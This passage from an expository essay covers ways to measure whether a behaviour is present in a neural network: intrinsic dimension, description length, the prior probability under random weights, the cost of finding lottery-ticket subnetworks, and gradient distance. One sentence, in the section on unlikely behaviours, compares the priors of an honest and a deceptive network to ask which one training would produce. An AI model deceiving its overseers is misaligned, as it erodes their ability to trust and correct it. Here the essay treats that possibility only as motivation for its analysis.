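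In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) started from pre-trained weights instead. The language model RoBERTa-Large needed about 200 numbers, less than a kilobyte, to reach 90% of its full performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also pre-trained a smaller version from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling, although pre-training did not include those tasks. They interpreted this as a fall in each task's description length given the model, which is close to the measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues later made precise.

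*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses intrinsic dimension to compare different ways of writing out the reasoning for school maths problems. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) cautions that the measured value depends on the tolerance and training method. In its experiments, pruned and retrained networks often did well with fewer adjustable numbers than random directions required. But that comparison favours pruning because it doesn't count the bits needed to specify which weights remain.

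### The objection from running time

Description length ignores how long a program takes to run, and this can give absurd results. AlphaZero learned to play board games far better than any human by playing only against itself. The rules and the learning method are short, so a short script could retrain it from scratch. By the argument for seeds, its trained weights therefore save very little description length on the task of playing well. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to argue that the classical theory misses something important about what a network learns.

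Levin proposed adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. This penalty is too small here, because even 10²³ steps would add only about 76 bits. Finzi and colleagues set a strict time limit instead. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) restates their definition as choosing, from the programs that meet the limit, the one that minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. A program that must choose a move within a minute has no time to retrain AlphaZero, so providing the trained weights makes the description much shorter.

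The seed bound survives a time limit, because generating random weights takes only a few operations per weight. A program can do this once and then run the network as usual. A time limit therefore separates trained from random weights more clearly than the original measure does. (The time needed to find the program in the first place is a different cost.)

### The objection that C(T) is unknown

Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the saving directly, because they have no good estimate of C(T). Subtracting one upper bound from another could give a result that is too high or too low. Nobody has proved that a 4,358-bit program couldn't solve most school maths problems without a trained model, though it is hard to believe that one could. Their version of the superficial alignment hypothesis therefore relies on C(T|θ) and assumes that the tasks are complex.

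For a random network this gap does little harm, because the bounds on the saving hold whatever C(T) is. It also does little harm when we compare two networks on the same task. C(T) is the same for both, so it cancels:

I(T; θ) − I(T; θ′) = C(T|θ′) − C(T|θ).

The remaining lengths are only upper bounds, and they can depend heavily on the search method. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained language model, by changing just 13 numbers, which take 208 bits. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, its score on the school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. (Another table in the paper lists the unadapted model at 88.2%, which would make the gain much smaller.) Training on worked solutions with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times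 larger to match reinforcement learning. If we compared two networks using a different method for each, we could easily mistake the difference between the methods for a difference in what the networks contain.

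## The probability that random weights compute the behaviour

The description lengths in the previous section depend on someone finding a short program. Another measure of presence is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the behaviour.

Let B be the set of all functions that meet some standard, such as reading at least 90% of digits correctly. The prior probability of the behaviour under random weights is

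P(B) = Pr_θ[f(·; θ) ∈ B],

the chance that a network computes one of these functions before it has seen any data. We can express it in bits as −log₂ P(B), so a behaviour with a prior of 10 bits turns up once in 1,024 draws. We can also keep the weights fixed and toss a coin for each mask entry:

P(B | θ) = Pr_m[f(·; m ⊙ θ) ∈ B].

In bits, P(B | θ) is the corrected mask length from the section on masks.

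P(B) depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the weights, so it is the same for every seed and can't distinguish one network from another. P(B | θ) can differ between networks. Its average over all draws of θ is the prior probability of B for networks with about half their weights set to zero. A random draw of θ rarely gives a value much larger than this average, for the same reason that chance rarely shortens a description by many bits.

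### All 512 versions of a tiny network

A small example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Two ReLU neurons receive both inputs, and an output neuron combines their results. Each of the three neurons also adds a constant, called a bias. Every weight and bias is +1 or −1, except that the output bias is +½ or −½, so that the output is never exactly zero. A positive output means yes. These nine two-way choices give 512 networks, few enough to check one by one.

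| The network answers yes | Networks out of 512 | Share | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| never | 172 | 33.6% | 1.6 |
| when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0 | 19 | 3.7% | 4.8 |
| when at least one input is 1 (OR) | 17 | 3.3% | 4.9 |
| when both inputs are 1 (AND) | 15 | 2.9% | 5.1 |
| when x₁ is 1 | 6 | 1.2% | 6.4 |
| when exactly one input is 1 (XOR) | 2 | 0.4% | 8.0 |

There are sixteen possible functions of two yes-or-no inputs, and at least two of the networks compute each one. All sixteen therefore pass the test of whether some choice of weights computes them. But the two constant functions ("never" and "always") account for two thirds of the networks, and "never" is 86 times as common as XOR.

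The prior avoids the triviality argument because it can differ between behaviours that are all present in a random network. A random network with n weights contains a behaviour if at least one of its 2ⁿ masks computes it, so the prior of a behaviour that is present can be anything from zero to n bits. For the earlier network with two billion weights, that range is zero to two billion bits.

Checking every weight setting soon becomes impossible as networks grow. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* describes a full count for a single neuron with seven yes-or-no inputs. Its seven weights and one bias take three bits each, which gives 2²⁴ settings, or about 16.8 million. Seven yes-or-no inputs allow 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, so nearly all of them have a prior of exactly zero in this network.

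### Simple functions take up most of the space

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with the same seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, which can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions. They drew up to 10¹⁰ sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. The function in r-th place had a probability of about

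1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), or 1/(88.7r).

By this formula, the most common function appears in 1.1% of draws, and the rarest in about one draw in 10⁴⁰. The 2⁶⁴ most common functions account for half of the draws, though they are only about one in every 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions. The probabilities of the rarest functions are extrapolated, because 10¹⁰ draws are too few to detect a function that appears once in 10⁴⁰.

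The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 answers in a row and measured how much a standard compression method shortened them. Every common function compressed well, as a general inequality between probability and description length predicts. Other measures of simplicity, such as the length of the shortest logical formula, gave similar results.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether this bias affects what networks learn by changing its strength. They used ten-layer networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of the ReLU. When they increased the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8, the bias towards simple functions weakened. They then trained networks with each setting to answer correctly on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The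 networks with larger starting weights did much worse on simple targets.

Even at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Most random draws were still complex, because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, while the probability of each one shrinks more slowly. At a standard deviation of 1, the probability shrinks about as fast as the number grows, so a random draw is about equally likely to have any complexity.

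Only some networks are biased towards simplicity, as Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Neural Redshift*. They took many kinds of untrained networks with two inputs, plotted each network's output as a greyscale picture, and measured the picture's fine detail. ReLU networks gave smooth pictures at every depth and weight size tested. Networks with tanh or sine functions gave much more detailed pictures as the depth or the weights increased. Normalisation layers and connections that skip a layer made the output simpler, while multiplying signals together, as attention does, made it more complex. Untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 also produced fairly repetitive text, and replacing their nonlinear function with tanh or sine made the text less repetitive.

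Teney and colleagues built a network from sine waves in which every frequency was equally likely. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train the network, but the trained network was practically useless on new inputs.

### Drawing weights until they fit

Suppose we want the tiny network to learn from three examples: no for (0, 0), yes for (1, 0) and yes for (0, 1). Of the 512 networks, 19 give these answers. Seventeen of them compute OR and two compute XOR, so if we draw networks at random until one fits, we get OR 89% of the time. Both functions fit the examples equally well, so the preference for OR comes from the prior.

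This method is called guess and check, and a short argument shows when it should work. Consider all the weights that give a wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of new inputs. Each such setting fits n random training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−εn), so on average the bad settings that survive take up at most that share of weight space. If the settings that fit the examples take up a share of 2⁻ᵇ in total, most of them must be good once εn is somewhat larger than b ln 2. A randomly chosen network that fits should therefore have an error of at most about

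b ln 2 / n.

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied a rigorous version of this bound to networks that sorted images into two groups, such as the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 digit images, the upper bound on the error was 13.4%, and the actual error was 2.3%. This bound implies that random weights give all 10,000 correct labels with a probability of about 2⁻²⁰⁶⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the images, so the average labelling has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. By this measure the correct labels are far more present than arbitrary ones, a difference that the mask lengths for pictures of clothes could not show.

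The advantage is much smaller for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The same calculation gives about 9,550 bits for a convolutional network and 10,500 bits for a fully connected one, for which the correct labels are less probable than the average labelling. These figures rely on treating the networks as infinitely wide and on a further approximation that seems to overestimate the probabilities.

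In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried guess and check on real images, drawing the weights of a small image network uniformly between −1 and 1 until it classified every training image correctly. One test used 16 MNIST images from two classes. An average labelling of 16 images turns up once in about 65,000 draws, which is practical, but 10,000 images would take about 2²⁰⁶⁰ draws. In these small tests, the networks they found were about as accurate on new images as ones trained with SGD.

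*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes the resulting conjecture, the volume hypothesis, as the claim that networks would still generalise if they were trained by guess and check instead of gradient descent. Teney and colleagues repeated Chiang's experiment with their sine-wave network, and it failed. So the hypothesis, if it is right, holds only for certain architectures.

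We can also check whether the two methods find the same functions equally often. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starts, stopped each one when it first got every training example right, and counted how often each set of answers on the test images appeared. Mingard and colleagues report that, for many datasets and architectures, these frequencies roughly match those expected from random weights, but their tests use small datasets or small networks.

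In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a result that connects the prior to bare existence. Suppose a small network of width w fits the data, and we draw the weights of a much larger network, of width W and depth D, uniformly from all the settings that fit. The larger network can compute the same function if w neurons in each layer copy the small network and take no input from the others. This constrains roughly wWD weights, those leading into the copy, and leaves most of the others free. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, about 100,000 of the ten million weights are constrained. If each of these has to be right to 20 bits, the function's prior is at least about 2 to the power of −2,000,000.

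So if a small network computes the behaviour, this guarantees that at least a minimum share of weight space does too, and the smaller the network, the larger the guaranteed share. The guarantee also applies to the digit readers that mislabel images, and only the training data rule those out. By the bound above, the example needs well over a million training images before the guarantee is useful.

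### The chance of drawing a trained language model

A language model is far too large to find by sampling random weights, but the probability of drawing one can be estimated by starting from its trained weights. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, moved away from a trained model's weights in many random directions, each time stopping when the model's predictions had changed by a fixed small amount. They combined the distances into an estimate of how likely the initial distribution is to produce weights inside the region those distances mark out.

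The estimated probability that random weights make almost exactly the same predictions as Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, is one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. Here, "almost exactly the same" means within 0.01 nats of KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities). The probability that random weights predict text as well as Pythia 31M, whether or not their predictions match, must be higher, but nobody has estimated by how much.

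The number is probably an underestimate even of the quantity it is meant to measure. For example, a region in 1,000 dimensions might extend 1 unit along half of its axes and 0.01 along the other half. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, so the region's extent in that direction is limited by the short ones to about 0.014 units. The region has the same volume as a ball of radius 0.1, but a typical measurement would give the volume of a ball of radius 0.014, which is about 850 orders of magnitude smaller. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by favouring directions in which the model changes slowly, but they say it is still unclear how close they came to the true value.

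The estimate is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits needed to store one. Some of the excess could be real, if training moved many weights to values that the initial distribution rarely produces. The method also misses regions elsewhere in weight space that give the same predictions. For example, the 1,000 neurons of a layer can be reordered in about 10²⁵⁶⁸ ways without changing what the network computes, but this correction is negligible next to an exponent of 360 million.

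Comparisons of volume between networks are probably more reliable than the totals. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network normally and another to do badly on held-out images while still fitting its training data. The second network generalised worse and ended up with a smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The volume shrank during training for both networks and for Pythia, so random weights became less likely to match each network as it learned.

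### Random changes to a trained model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured a local version of the prior. They added random noise to every weight of a trained language model and asked how often its score on a task improved. Their solution density is

δ(m) = Pr_ε[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where s is the score, m is the required improvement, and each entry of ε comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005.

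They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. On school maths problems, the share of random weight changes that left the score at least as high as before rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share also rose with size when they counted only changes that improved the score by a minimum amount, such as five percentage points. Most of the changes that helped with one task made the model worse at others.

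Gan and Isola then tried 5,000 random changes to a model, kept the 50 best and combined their answers by vote. This often matched standard post-training methods that used the same amount of computation. Naming one of 5,000 changes takes 12.3 bits, so a single successful change adds very little information to the model. Some of the gains are superficial. When a three-billion-weight model was tested on school maths problems, 19 percentage points of the final accuracy came from answers that had been right before but in the wrong format, and 12 points came from problems the model had previously got wrong. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) attribute the dense improvements to shifts in the model's internal state that are the same for every input.

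Gan and Isola measured δ only around trained weights, so none of these densities describes a random network. On Countdown, the same procedure applied to untrained models scored close to zero at every size. In a smaller experiment, a network had to continue a curve from its first few values. After training on a mixture of curves, many of 1,000 random changes to its weights gave plausible continuations, and some fitted a test line well. From two standard random initialisations, no change did, even with noise large enough to vary the predictions visibly. The thicket therefore seems to come from pre-training, and it doesn't support the claim that an untrained network already contains these skills.

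For untrained networks, the formula also only makes sense with a positive margin or a fixed pass mark. If a network scores zero, every change leaves its score at least as high, so δ(0) is 100%.

### The choice of starting distribution

The prior can change greatly with the scale of the random weights. In an earlier section's example, about one random neuron in 6,300 contained x₁ + x₂ to within 0.03 when the weights came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 10, the figure is one in 235,000. With 0.1, weights close to 1 are so rare that the figure is about one in 10⁴⁴.

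The scale of the weights matters less when only the sign of the output counts. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by ten leaves every yes-or-no answer unchanged. Consistent with this, Mingard and colleagues found that scale made little difference to the prior in their ReLU networks, but a large difference with tanh. In their own experiment, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that drawing the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one also had little effect.

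The distribution that produced a network's starting weights is the natural choice for a claim about what the network contained before training. Using it removes most of the arbitrariness, but reports of a prior need to state the distribution too. Engineers can also then change how present a behaviour is by changing a single setting.

### Unlikely behaviours that training reaches easily

A behaviour with a tiny prior is not necessarily hard to learn. Ordinary training produced Pythia 31M, whose exact predictions have a prior probability of perhaps 2 to the power of minus one billion. Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a task with a rapidly alternating pattern, which random ReLU weights almost never produce. The networks still learned all the training examples, although they failed on new ones.

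Valle Pérez and colleagues mention an even clearer case, a 2017 experiment by Zhang and others in which networks memorised random labels for CIFAR-10 photographs in not much more time than they took to learn the correct ones. For a convolutional network in the two-class version above, the correct labels are about 10¹³⁵ times (450 bits) more probable than the average labelling, so random labels would be impossible to learn if training time followed the prior.

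According to the volume hypothesis, gradient descent finds weights that fit the data, and the prior affects which of the fitting functions it finds. The hypothesis doesn't predict that training time follows the prior. It is therefore fair to compare the priors of two behaviours only when they fit the training data equally well. If an honest and a deceptive network would give the same answers throughout training, the ratio of their priors is some evidence about which one training will produce. The prior may hardly matter if the data distinguish between them. For instance, when we add a fourth example to the tiny network's training set, with the answer "no" for (1, 1), XOR is the only function that still fits, so guess and check finds it every time despite its prior of 0.4%.

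## The cost of finding a subnetwork that is known to exist

The strong lottery ticket theorem guarantees that a good mask exists, but it gives no practical way to find one from data. Even a network with 300 weights has too many masks to try them all. The search cost of a behaviour is the computation needed to find a mask, a set of weights or a program that shows it, and this can be enormous even when the behaviour is certainly present.

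The amount of computation needed depends mostly on what the searcher already has. Someone with a trained digit reader only has to copy it into the random network, which takes little computation, while someone with only labelled images also has to work out how to read digits. These tasks are easy to confuse because both end with a mask on a random network.

### Copying a trained network

As the proof of the theorem showed, copying a network comes down to many small, independent subset-sum problems.

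Pensia and colleagues copied their MNIST network in this way. They used a general-purpose optimisation program to solve one subset-sum problem for each of the 397,000 weights, which took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, or about seven core-seconds per weight. Simply trying every subset would probably have been much faster. Even with 21 random numbers per weight, the figure they give, each weight has only 2.1 million subsets. At a billion sums per second, a single core could check them all for every weight in about 14 minutes.

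Horowitz and Sahni published a faster method, called meet in the middle, in 1974. It splits the n numbers into two halves, lists the sum of every subset of each half, and looks for a pair of sums, one from each list, that add up to the target value. This takes about 2 × 2^(n/2) sums instead of 2ⁿ. In the earlier example of a random network with 20 layers of 10,000 neurons, each weight of the target network requires solving two subset-sum problems with about 26 numbers each. Meet in the middle needs about 16,000 sums per problem and 12 billion for the whole target network, so a laptop could finish in minutes.

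However, somebody must already have the target. Kumar and colleagues call it "merely a proof artifact" that nobody knows in practice. Obtaining a digit reader this way takes all the computation needed to train one, plus a little more to copy it. Copying a version that reads every 3 as an 8 would take just as little computation.

### Why an NP-hard problem can be easy

Subset sum is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The copying is still easy, partly because NP-hardness concerns how running time grows with the number of items, and here there are only 26.

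Hard cases of subset sum also need very large numbers. A textbook method from 1957 keeps a table of all the sums reached so far, which takes about n²Δ steps for n whole numbers no larger than Δ. *Subset Sum in Almost-Linear Time* (Jin and Mao, 2026) reduced this to little more than n + Δ. If a computer stores each weight in 16 bits, Δ is at most about 65,000, and the problem is easy for any number of weights.

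NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, no fast method solves every instance, but typical instances may still be easy. Jin and Mao point out that subset sum is easy for random whole numbers of moderate size, because the sums fill the middle of their range without gaps. The lottery ticket theorem relies on a similar filling of the range.

When the numbers are very large, every known method takes exponential time. In January 2026, the survey *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* listed a substantial improvement on 2^(n/2) as an open question. In October, OpenAI released a method that takes about 2^(0.49n) steps. *Subset Sum via Partial Match* (Li and Ye, 2026) independently beat the old record with a different method, but only by a factor of 2^(n/450,000). For random instances, *Subset Balancing and Generalized Subset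 Sum via Lattices* (2026) gives the record as 2^(0.283n), under some heuristic assumptions. For 100 numbers, ignoring constant factors, that is about 2²⁸ steps, compared with 2⁴⁹ for OpenAI's method and 2⁵⁰ for meet in the middle.

### Good partitions that no fast method finds

The number partitioning problem shows that a solution can be known to exist and still be very hard to find. The task is to divide n random numbers into two groups whose sums are as nearly equal as possible. This is closely related to subset sum, because fixing the difference between the two sums also fixes each sum.

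The best fast method known, which Karmarkar and Karp published in 1982, repeatedly puts the two largest numbers in opposite groups. This has the same effect as replacing them with their difference. The eight random numbers from the earlier example, without their minus signs, are

0.88, 0.74, 0.62, 0.41, 0.35, 0.23, 0.17, 0.09.

We replace 0.88 and 0.74 with their difference, 0.14, then 0.62 and 0.41 with 0.21, and continue until one number remains. That number, 0.03, is the difference between the sums of the two groups. In this case no partition gives a smaller difference.

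With more numbers, the differencing method does much worse than the best possible partition. *Algorithmic Obstructions in the Random Number Partitioning Problem* (Gamarnik and Kızıldağ, 2021) reviews the known results. For n numbers drawn from a bell curve, the best partition has a difference of about √n × 2⁻ⁿ, which is around 10⁻²⁹ for 100 numbers. The differencing method reaches roughly n^(−0.72 ln n), or 2 × 10⁻⁷ for 100 numbers. The far better partition almost certainly exists, but no known polynomial-time method comes close to it for large n.

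Gamarnik and Kızıldağ looked for the reason in how the good partitions are arranged. They proved that any two partitions close to the best one are either almost identical (apart from swapping the groups) or much less alike, with nothing in between, which is called the overlap gap property. They used a version of this property for larger sets of partitions to prove that an algorithm can't get close to the best partition if its output changes only slightly when the numbers do. The differencing method seems to be stable in this sense, but the obstacle doesn't extend to the much larger differences it reaches.

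Such evidence matters because there is no general theory of NP-hardness for random instances. In *Strong Low Degree Hardness for the Number Partitioning Problem*, Mallarapu and Sellke (2025) showed that algorithms that sum many functions, each depending on at most D of the numbers, can't achieve a difference much smaller than 2⁻ᴰ. This suggests that reaching 2⁻ᴱ takes time roughly exponential in E. A simple method already achieves that running time by roughly balancing all but about E of the numbers, then trying every arrangement of the rest.

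Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better than differencing, provided that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the best-known problem is to find a short step from one point to another. (In a related use of such assumptions, cryptography allows a function to sit in a network's weights where no efficient search finds it without a key.)

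In November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice problems. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* adds that the attack applies to lattices with special structure, and that three companion papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's assumption is about lattices in general, so the attack doesn't seem to affect it.

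The lottery ticket theorem relies on the same kind of hard-to-find solution. It allows only about log(1/ε) random numbers per weight, so the error has to be exponentially small in that number. Copying takes little compute only because 26 numbers are few enough to search exhaustively. A larger random network would make the search easier. By the formula above, about 150 random numbers per problem should be enough for differencing, suitably adapted, to match the accuracy of the best subset of 26. The larger network would also contain copies that are far more accurate, but we wouldn't need to find them.

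### Searching with only data

Without a target network, the problem no longer splits into one small problem per weight. Nobody knows what each weight should be, and whether the mask should keep one connection depends on which others it keeps.

Malach and colleagues show that this search is hard in general. A large enough random network with three layers contains a good copy of every two-layer network below a certain size. A fast algorithm that found the lowest-error mask for any data would therefore find a subnetwork about as good as the best two-layer network of that size. Earlier work had shown that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can do this for all data, so under those assumptions no such mask-finding algorithm exists. Pensia and colleagues cite this result when they remark that pruning a random network for accuracy is NP-hard in the worst case.

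The difficulty is common to learning and isn't specific to masks. Gradient descent can't be guaranteed to find the best weights for all data either, but ordinary training still learns to classify photographs because they are not the worst case. The hardness result therefore doesn't rule out finding masks for useful tasks. However, the existence of a good mask doesn't reduce the computation needed for learning.

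Interpretability researchers face a similar search when they look inside a trained network for a circuit, a small set of neurons or connections that accounts for a behaviour. This search can also be hard. Suppose a neuron has whole-number weights and all its inputs are 1. Deciding whether some mask makes it output exactly 42 is the subset-sum problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of the search in fully connected networks. Many are intractable, often even when an approximate answer is enough, but some less demanding versions can be solved efficiently. These are again worst-case results, so they don't show how hard it is to find a circuit in a typical trained network, or a mask in a random one.

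### How researchers find masks in practice

The standard search method is edge-popup, which Ramanujan and colleagues used to find the ImageNet subnetwork. It gives every weight a score, and the mask keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer, for example the top half. The masked network classifies a batch of labelled images, and gradient descent then adjusts the scores while the weights stay fixed.

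A small change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was, so the true gradient is almost always zero. Edge-popup avoids this by calculating the gradient as if each score multiplied its connection. If a connection with weight w carries a signal z into a neuron with total input I, its score s changes by

s ← s − η · (∂L/∂I) · w · z,

where L is the loss and η the step size. The score therefore rises if more of the signal wz would lower the loss. Deleted connections get new scores too, so they can return to the subnetwork later.

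A step of edge-popup takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training on the whole random network, plus the ranking of the scores. That network is usually larger than a trained one of equal accuracy (about three times larger in the ImageNet case). The search may also need more steps. In a second experiment on MNIST, Pensia and colleagues trained their fully connected comparison networks for ten passes through the data, but ran edge-popup for 10 to 100 passes and reported the best result.

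In *Finding Strong Lottery Ticket Networks with Genetic Algorithms*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) searched for subnetworks without using gradients. They started with 100 random masks and measured each one's classification accuracy on the training examples. In every generation they combined some of the better masks, flipped single entries in others, added a few new random masks and kept the best 100.

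This worked well on small problems with two classes. When separating two interlocking crescents of points, the largest networks roughly matched ordinary training. On the harder task of separating two concentric rings, the best average accuracy was 91.6%, close to that of training. The masks were also more accurate than those from edge-popup. The method was much less accurate with more classes. It usually separated two kinds of handwritten digit perfectly, but averaged just over 54% accuracy on all ten.

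With two of the three weight distributions, edge-popup never did better than guessing on the rings. Altmann and colleagues leave the cause open, but there may have been no accurate subnetwork to find. Those runs apparently lacked the random biases that the others had. Without biases, a ReLU network must assign the same class to every point along a straight line out from the centre, because scaling the input only scales the outputs. Every such line crosses both rings, so if this explanation is right, no mask could have done better than 50%.

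### Whether the search does the learning

Edge-popup and the genetic method both get all their information about the task from labelled examples, as ordinary training does. In one genetic run on the rings, the best of the first 100 random masks was less than 65% accurate. Picking the best of 100 masks takes at most 6.6 bits from the labels. About 100 further generations of selection raised accuracy to about 91%, so most of the improvement over guessing came from those generations.

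There would be a stronger case for crediting the random network with the behaviour if the search needed fewer examples or less computation than training a network on the same data. The evidence so far suggests the opposite. The genetic method tests 100 masks per generation, so 200 generations take 20,000 passes through the training data. Altmann and colleagues used 1,000 passes for ordinary training. Each training pass takes about three times as much computation as a test pass, because it also calculates gradients, so the genetic search took roughly seven times as much computation overall. Training probably didn't need all 1,000 passes, so the real ratio may be higher.

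The search takes the same average amount of computation for the correct digit names as for swapped ones, as with any measure that treats the ten output neurons alike. Completely arbitrary labels might take more, but the difference would reflect the architecture rather than one particular random network.

### Charging for length and time together

Description length ignores running time, so a mask can have a short description and still be impossible to find in practice. Suppose we have 10,000 random whole numbers, each so long that only a few ways of splitting them into two groups give equal sums. A program of a few hundred bits can try every split and print the first one that works. Given the numbers, that split therefore has a very short description, but the program would take far too long to finish.

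Levin's proposal from the AlphaZero example, to add the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, gives a combined measure. For a mask m in a random network θ, it is

Kt(m | θ) = min over p of [ |p| + log₂ t(p) ],

where p is any program that prints m when it can read θ, |p| is its length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes.

In the partition example, the length and running time of the program that tries every partition total about 10,000 bits, nearly all from running time. A program that lists which group each number belongs to also totals 10,000 bits, nearly all from length. The meet-in-the-middle method lowers the total to about 5,000 bits, OpenAI's method to about 4,900, and the best method for random numbers to about 2,830.

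Someone who doesn't know which program will work can run all of them side by side, giving each program p a share 2^(−|p|) of the computing time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about 2^|p| × t steps in total. The logarithm of that total is |p| + log₂ t, which is the reason for using the logarithm of the running time. Adding one bit to the program doubles the time this blind search takes, as does doubling the program's running time.

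For ordinary masks, however, the running time hardly affects the total. The optimisation program that copied the MNIST network performed perhaps 10¹⁶ operations, which adds 53 bits, while the rounded weights of the target take 2.6 million bits. The combined measure is most useful for behaviours that are easy to specify but very hard to find. In other cases, reporting the length and the search time separately is more informative.

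### The objection that search cost measures our algorithms

A critic could say that the computation needed to find a subnetwork reflects the search methods people have invented so far, not the network. OpenAI's algorithm reduced the computation needed for very large subset-sum problems without changing any of the numbers. Even small changes to a method can affect how good its solution is. Differencing the numbers in pairs (largest with second largest, third with fourth, and so on) before sorting again leaves a final difference of about 1/n. For 100 numbers, that is around 0.01, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the standard version. Pensia and colleagues also found that the performance of edge-popup depended on how the random network was wired, even with about the same number of weights.

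This criticism is fair for any measured amount of computation, which is only an upper bound on the minimum, like the program lengths in the earlier section. The minimum over all possible methods doesn't depend on which methods have been discovered, and Levin's measure is a minimum of this kind, but we rarely know its value. A single search that succeeds with little computation shows that a behaviour is easy to find, whereas a claim that it is hard to find usually rests on an unproved assumption or covers only some types of algorithm.

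Even if we knew the true minimum computation needed to find the subnetwork, we would learn little about one particular random draw. Someone with a different network can regenerate the lucky one from its seed in a few seconds and search that instead, as in the seed-swap test, so the minimum is nearly the same for both networks.

The dependence on the algorithm can be an advantage when we want to predict what training will produce, because the computation required by the method engineers use matters more than the minimum over all methods. A subnetwork that only an exhaustive search could find is unlikely to affect a network trained by gradient descent, even though it was present from the start.

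## Gradient steps and distance from the starting weights

Gradient descent is the search that engineers actually run, so another way to measure presence is to ask how far gradient descent has to go. Suppose we start from random weights θ₀ and train until the network first reaches a pass mark on some task. The gradient distance is either the number of steps this takes, T, or the movement in the weights,

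‖θ_T − θ₀‖,

which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. If a behaviour takes few steps or little movement, the starting network was in some sense close to it.

The number of gradient steps and the distance from the starting weights are both easy to measure, but neither is very informative alone. In a wide network, almost any behaviour is a short distance from the starting weights, so a short distance can be as uninformative as the behaviour's mere presence in the random network.

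### Any labels are a short distance away

Take a network with one hidden layer of p neurons. For a given input, neuron i produces a number hᵢ, and the network's output is v₁h₁ + … + vₚhₚ. The output weights vᵢ start with random signs and a typical size of 1/√p, which keeps the output at a similar size however wide the network is. Suppose the hᵢ have a typical size of 1 and we want to raise the output by 1. The smallest change in the output weights that does this is

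Δvᵢ = hᵢ / (h₁² + … + hₚ²) ≈ hᵢ / p.

| Width p | Typical starting weight | Change in each weight | Total movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The output changes by the same amount in every row. The small weight changes all push the output in the same direction, so their effects add up, while the contributions of the random starting weights mostly cancel.

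Amari (2020), in *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood*, extends this to n training examples. If n stays fixed while the width grows, then with high probability moving the weights by about 1/√p is enough to give the network any chosen outputs on those examples, within a fixed bound. The outputs on n examples depend only on the weight vector's components in n of the p directions. A random vector of length 1 has a component of only about 1/√p in any one direction, so replacing those n components with ones that produce the chosen outputs hardly moves the vector. Amari gives similar arguments for networks in which all the weights can change, including deep ones.

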